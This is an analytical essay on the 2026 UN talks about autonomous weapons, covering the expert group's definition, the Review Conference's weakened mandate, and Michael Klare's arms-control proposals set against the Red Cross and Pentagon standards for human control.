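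The report finally contains a definition, which a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), summarises. The definition keeps the draft's broad description of weapons that attack without an operator's intervention, and applies to those that can cause death. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing.

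That exclusion draws part of the distinction that Klare tried to draw in 2019. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by the firing crew is outside the definition. A Harpy that hunts for radars over several hours seems to be inside it, because nobody has chosen which radar to attack or when. A Phalanx in automatic mode seems to be inside it too, although Klare did not count that gun as fully autonomous. The Ukrainian drones that Brave1 tested are probably outside, since a pilot picks the vehicle before AI guidance takes over for the last stretch of the flight. If so, the definition leaves out much of the AI guidance that Ukraine is now adopting.

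The agreed elements also describe how states should keep the weapons lawful. A responsible chain of human command must oversee their use, and responsibility can never pass to a machine. States should set appropriate limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and geographical area of an operation, and should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators' tendency to trust the machine too much.

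Limits on duration and area would address drones that circle a city for hours after a commander last made a judgment. But the text doesn't specify how many hours or square kilometres, and each government would decide what was appropriate, as it would under the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The text lost several stronger provisions before delegations reached consensus. According to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said on 3 September that he had removed one much-debated paragraph because he could find no acceptable verb. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and "should" might have weakened existing duties. He said the paragraph might return in future negotiations.

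Switzerland called what remained a minimum and warned against weakening it further. A week later, after the group adopted the report, Switzerland regretted the loss of some elements it considered central. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The Red Cross wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users can't predict. Neither ban made it into the text, 日本時事新聞 reports, although the second had broad support.

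The elements are not binding. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye saying that it joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations. France and Portugal had reminded colleagues that they were not writing a treaty. Still, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report incomplete but good enough to start negotiations, and Austria agreed. The United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgment, then said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies.

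### How the Review Conference avoided the word "negotiate"

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the Convention's members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States had voted for the December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus in opposing this one. China abstained. A week earlier 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had asked for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The United Kingdom did not join them.

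Governments brought very different plans to the Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty within a year. The United States proposed a non-binding document, which it said states could update more easily and apply without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's comparison of the conference documents.

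| Plan | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Alternative in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Mandate that states adopted | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report for the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

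Russia objected to the conference's agenda on the first day, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports, and the states never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Even so, a clear majority backed negotiating a protocol by 2028, according to Løvold of Lex International, which favours a treaty. At the midpoint, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that wanted binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

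Løvold describes how the text then shrank. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording that states still dispute. On Friday afternoon they were discussing a "framework protocol", which few of them seemed to understand. This became a protocol, then an instrument that might contain both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, under the draft, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Delegates in the corridors said that Russia's negotiators had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

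Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. This seems mostly right about Russia, which had asked in September for the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States got less of what it wanted. It had sought five years and an explicitly non-binding document, but it got two years, and whether the document will be binding remains open. In practice the difference may be small, because either country can still refuse a binding text in 2028.

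ABC News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Even Russia accepts that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, so NPR went too far in writing that they would "remain unregulated" for at least two more years. States still lack a treaty with rules written for autonomy.

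### What can happen before 2028

The new mandate goes further than the old one. The conference endorsed the September elements, and the expert group must now turn them into an instrument that explains which principles of the laws of war apply and how states should carry them out. The group will also consider whether the law needs developing. Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

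The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, so it will have about 20 days to write the instrument and settle its legal status. It took 30 days to agree on the elements, and did so only after dropping the most divisive parts. It must also adopt its report by consensus, so any one government can block even a recommendation for a treaty.

Løvold thinks that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. But the majority that wants a treaty may not do so. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the talks outside the Convention, which it said would divide states and leave out some important ones. Panama supported negotiating a new protocol to the Convention and mentioned another option, a conference called by a majority under Article 8. It also suggested that five days a year would be enough if the group was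 going to repeat old discussions.

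## What limits does Klare support, and how strong is the case for them?

Klare wants governments to slow the military use of AI, keep people in control of weapons and eventually accept some legally binding limits. In his main writings on the subject, he does not call for a ban on autonomous weapons. The binding rules he describes in most detail are meant to prevent nuclear war.

### Three strategies from 2019

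In his 2019 article, Klare sets out three ways to control autonomous weapons. One, which about two dozen states wanted, was a CCW protocol banning the development, deployment or use of fully autonomous weapons. Supporters argued that only a ban would prevent violations of the laws of war, and that it would also make accidental escalation less likely. Opponents expected engineers to make the weapons intelligent enough to obey those laws.

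France and Germany instead proposed a political declaration with a non-binding code of conduct. States would promise to keep humans responsible for these weapons at all times and able to switch off any that malfunction. The code could also include ways to hold states accountable for misdeeds and a request that they test new systems openly before using them. Supporters of a ban objected that a code wouldn't stop the arms race. Others doubted that a ban was achievable and thought a code was the best option available.

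Klare's third strategy was to focus on the moral objection to letting machines kill. This is an argument for a ban, not a separate kind of agreement, but it calls for a different reply. Better sensors might satisfy someone who worries about mistaken attacks on civilians, but not someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill, even when it identifies the target correctly.

Klare doesn't choose among the three. He urges policymakers to "weigh the advantages of a total ban and consider other measures" before the weapons spread. He mentions a ban's advantages but not its drawbacks, which suggests some sympathy for it.

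### Klare's step-by-step plan

By December 2020 Klare had made autonomous weapons part of a larger plan that also covered hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks and military AI. In *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, Klare (2020) calls existing efforts to control these technologies valuable but argues that they neglect the growing risk of nuclear war.

Klare's plan starts with steps that need little agreement between governments. Researchers would publicise the dangers, and scientists from China, Russia and the United States would meet unofficially to discuss limits. Officials would then hold their own talks, while each military adopted restraints in the hope that its rivals would copy them. Formal agreements would come last, and could begin as non-binding promises and become treaties "as trust grows".

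Klare writes that such agreements would require people to keep "ultimate control" of every weapon they use in war. He applies this to autonomous weapons and to software that helps commanders make decisions. He doesn't define "ultimate control". It could mean only that a commander can cancel a mission, even if a machine picks every target. On a stricter reading, a person would have to approve each attack.

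He is more specific about what binding agreements should cover first. He wants them to prohibit cyber and missile attacks on another state's nuclear command systems, prevent swarms of autonomous weapons from attacking its missile submarines and mobile launchers, and strictly limit decision-support software. The rule on swarms would forbid only these attacks, so an army could still use autonomous drones against tanks or infantry.

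Klare kept this plan in *Assessing the Dangers* in February 2023, with the same priorities for binding limits. He also mentioned pursuing a ban through the General Assembly, on the model of the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. The chapter on autonomous weapons now lists measures ranging from a ban to voluntary testing rules and ends by calling "these and other such control measures" increasingly essential, where it previously ended by inviting policymakers to weigh a total ban. This small change probably reflects the chapter's place in a longer plan more than a change of mind.

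The plan's main weakness is that its binding stage depends on trust between governments that barely talk to each other. The United States suspended its strategic stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and a year later Klare knew of no plans to resume them. He admits the difficulty and therefore begins with steps a country can take alone, but this leaves the limits he considers most important until last.

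Klare (2023) is more alarmed in *The Pentagon's Rush to Deploy AI-Enabled Weapons*, a December 2023 article for The Nation whose full headline includes the warning that this rush "is going to kill us all". He criticises Replicator, a programme that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced that August to offset China's larger stock of weapons with "multitude thousands" of cheap autonomous systems. Klare noticed that she spent one line on safety and most of her speeches on removing bureaucratic obstacles.

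Klare warns of catastrophe "unless greater effort is made to slow these endeavors", but doesn't specify how to slow them. The article's case for a treaty comes from Kmentt, the Austrian official, and from governments that agree with him. Klare reports their case sympathetically without adopting it.

### Voluntary rules or a treaty

Klare (2023), in *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*, uses two meetings in February 2023 to illustrate the choice between voluntary rules and a treaty. In Belén, Costa Rica, officials from nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean called for urgent negotiations on a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. A week earlier (Klare has the order wrong), the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit in The Hague on the responsible use of military AI, where participants favoured voluntary measures.

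At The Hague, the US official Bonnie Jenkins presented a political declaration that Washington had drafted. Signatories agree that they should test military AI rigorously, review whether its use would be legal, reduce unintended bias and be able to deactivate systems that behave unexpectedly. By March 2024, 52 countries had signed, Klare reported the following month, and representatives of nearly all of them met at the University of Maryland, where they agreed to form working groups and meet every year. Austria was preparing a conference in Vienna for 29–30 April to consider both binding and voluntary rules and to encourage states to contribute to the Secretary-General's study.

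In The Nation, Klare objects that the declaration is only a promise, with "no requirement to demonstrate compliance" and no penalty for breaking it. This is true, but many weapons treaties have the same weakness, including the protocol on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors either. A treaty adds a legal duty that military lawyers must apply, other governments can invoke, and a new administration can't quietly drop. The last point matters because US policy has changed a lot since 2024, when Washington still supported the Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

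Voluntary rules are quicker to write, and the United States was willing to lead on them. It is less clear that they would attract countries that would refuse a treaty. Klare and Liang report that 61 countries signed the non-binding "blueprint for action" at the second military AI summit, in Seoul in September 2024, and 30 did not, including China. The blueprint asked for little more than national strategies and "appropriate safeguards". If China won't sign even that, its absence from a treaty is a weaker reason to prefer voluntary rules.

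### What three standards would ask of a commander

Most governments say humans should keep some role in the use of force, but they disagree about how large. Suppose a commander wants to send a drone to spend four hours searching 40 square kilometres for rocket launchers and destroying any it finds. After one hour, the enemy jams the radio link. In the third hour, families fleeing the fighting stop to rest beside a launcher.

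Many supporters of a treaty want "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed legal definition, but the idea is that people must understand and influence each use of force well enough to be responsible for it. Before launch, the commander would need to know what the drone treats as a launcher and how often it makes mistakes. Once the link failed, the commander could not see the families or call off the attack, so the drone should probably stop attacking. Some supporters would require a person to approve every target. Others would accept a mission without a link if the search was short enough and the area empty enough for the commander's original judgment to still hold.

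The Pentagon's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) kept its older standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", along with requirements for training and realistic testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, this judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't require manual control. The commander could therefore exercise it entirely before launch. If tests had shown that the drone was reliable, and the commander had taken care and had no reason to expect civilians, the drone could keep searching after the link failed.

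CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the 2012 US directive didn't ban autonomous weapons and never used the phrase "human in the loop", although many people believe US policy requires one. It required senior officials to review each weapon rigorously before anyone developed it, with some exemptions. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the recognition that human judgment is valuable but thought the 2023 revision missed a chance to clear up the ambiguities. The wording may have changed again since the White House ordered another update in June 2026.

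The expert group in Geneva has used a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" suggests that the commander should be able to affect what happens after launch, and the elements that the group agreed in September 2026 include a provision for stopping the weapon where feasible. But jamming may make that infeasible, and the commander would then have to rely on limits set in advance. Each government would decide whether four hours and 40 square kilometres were appropriate. For this drone, the compromise could have much the same effect as the Pentagon's standard.

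Klare's "ultimate control" is compatible with all three. He would also apply it to software that recommends decisions to commanders, which a rule about autonomous weapons might not cover.

### Would a treaty add anything to existing law?

In March 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom proposed treating autonomous weapons as lawful if states had taken effective measures to prevent violations of the laws of war. Russia also considers existing law sufficient. No weapon is exempt from that law, so attacking civilians with an autonomous weapon is illegal even without a new treaty.

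But existing law leaves each state to decide what precautions are enough. Two governments could examine the same drone in good faith, and one might let it search a town for ten minutes and the other for six hours. A treaty could set the same limit for both. States did something similar in 1996, when CCW members agreed on detailed restrictions on mines and booby traps even though the laws of war already prohibited indiscriminate attacks.

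This reply works only if the treaty is more specific than the law it supplements. A treaty that just required states to set "appropriate" limits on time and area would mostly restate what they should already do.

### Definitions and inspections

A treaty also has to define the weapons it covers. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) described a debate in which nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Six weeks later the expert group adopted a definition by consensus, so the problem no longer looks insoluble. There will still be borderline cases. For example, if a pilot selects a column of vehicles and the drone selects which truck to hit, it's unclear whether a person has chosen the "specific target".

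How much this matters depends on what the treaty does. A total ban needs a precise definition, because any defensive weapon the definition covers becomes illegal. Rules on use can work with a broader definition. If it covered a ship's Phalanx gun and the treaty required a crew member to be able to switch the gun off, the navy would lose nothing, because the crew is already aboard.

Verification is a harder problem. Klare reported in 2020 that some say AI poses a severe challenge for arms control because inspectors can't count and monitor it as they do intercontinental missiles. A drone that needs a pilot's approval for each attack may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other within minutes, so inspectors would learn little about how a drone would behave after they left.

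Klare cites a possible answer from James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who was discussing a pledge not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Acton conceded that nobody could verify the pledge in the traditional way, but thought it would be "enforceable" because the victim could detect an intrusion and retaliate. His argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, because the victim of a drone strike knows that it happened but often can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Investigators can sometimes work this out from wreckage, as Ukrainian specialists tried to do after the strike in Zaporizhzhia.

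States could make cheating harder, though not impossible. They could record who authorised each mission and with what limits, and show these records to investigators after a suspicious attack. Klare suggests that rival powers exchange information about their rules for delegating decisions to machines. Limits on location would be easier to check than limits on software, at least for large ships and aircraft. A navy might notice foreign drone ships near its submarine bases without knowing anything about their code. Klare's proposal to protect missile submarines might therefore be easier to verify than a general ban, if states turned it into a rule about where such drones may go.

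### Would restraint cost civilian lives?

Jenkins argued at The Hague that AI would "increase accuracy and precision in the use of force" and so help protect civilians. The five governments made a similar claim about autonomous weapons in their Geneva proposal. Austria, Pakistan, the Non-Aligned Movement and campaign groups disputed it because they thought the weapons carried an unavoidable risk of battlefield disasters and needless harm to civilians.

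Both sides probably overstate their case. Much of the gain in precision comes from guidance, which helps a weapon hit the target that someone has chosen. A treaty could allow guidance and restrict only the machine's choice of target. Software can also warn a pilot that people are near a target, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not need to prevent that.

Restraint would have a drawback when a person can't take part. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a group of incoming missiles, and a pilot whose link fails can't guide a drone away from a house. In these cases, an autonomous weapon might do less harm than an alternative such as firing artillery at the whole area. A complete ban would rule out such a weapon even if tests showed it was safer. This is a good reason to prefer a treaty that bans the most dangerous uses and regulates the others.

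### What the Red Cross would ban

The Red Cross proposed a treaty of this kind in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as any designed or used to attack people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and only within limits on duration, area and the number of attacks. A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time.

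These rules would deal with most of Klare's examples from 2019. A drone with orders to attack any "adult male armed with gun" would be illegal, and so would a robot that searched for snipers to attack in a tenement. A pickup truck is not military by nature, so an autonomous weapon couldn't attack one even if it correctly detected the gun under the tarpaulin. A Harpy could still attack radars away from towns, and a warship could still shoot down missiles. The drone looking for rocket launchers would be legal only if its commander kept civilians out of its search area and could stop it, so it would have to stop attacking if the enemy jammed the link.

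The Red Cross proposal does much less about nuclear escalation, the danger that worries Klare most. A missile submarine is military by nature, and there are few civilians in the deep ocean, so a swarm that hunted submarines could meet nearly all of the proposal's conditions. Klare's separate agreement on submarines and mobile launchers would therefore still be needed if states adopted the whole proposal. That agreement would not protect the people in the tenement, so the Red Cross limits would be needed too.

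### A treaty without the major powers

States that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW, without waiting for consensus. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 such states, which is enough to do this, although some of them would rather keep the talks in Geneva. In April 2023, Klare thought a stalemate might lead to two systems, with some countries following voluntary rules and others joining a treaty outside the CCW.

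Opponents reply that such a treaty would restrain only countries that don't have the weapons. The nuclear ban treaty, which Klare mentions as a model, is evidence for this, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) are more encouraging. States negotiated both outside the CCW after finding its results too weak, and most of the world's governments joined. The United States joined neither, yet Textron, the last US company making cluster bombs, stopped in 2016 as orders fell and political opposition grew.

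That pressure has limits. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, and four of the five also abstained on the Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. Armies may find autonomy harder to give up than mines, because it helps drones keep working when jammed and because companies develop much of the software for civilian uses. A treaty along the lines of the Red Cross proposal would restrict these countries less than a total ban. They could still use autonomous weapons against tanks on a front line without civilians, but not against the infantry beside them.
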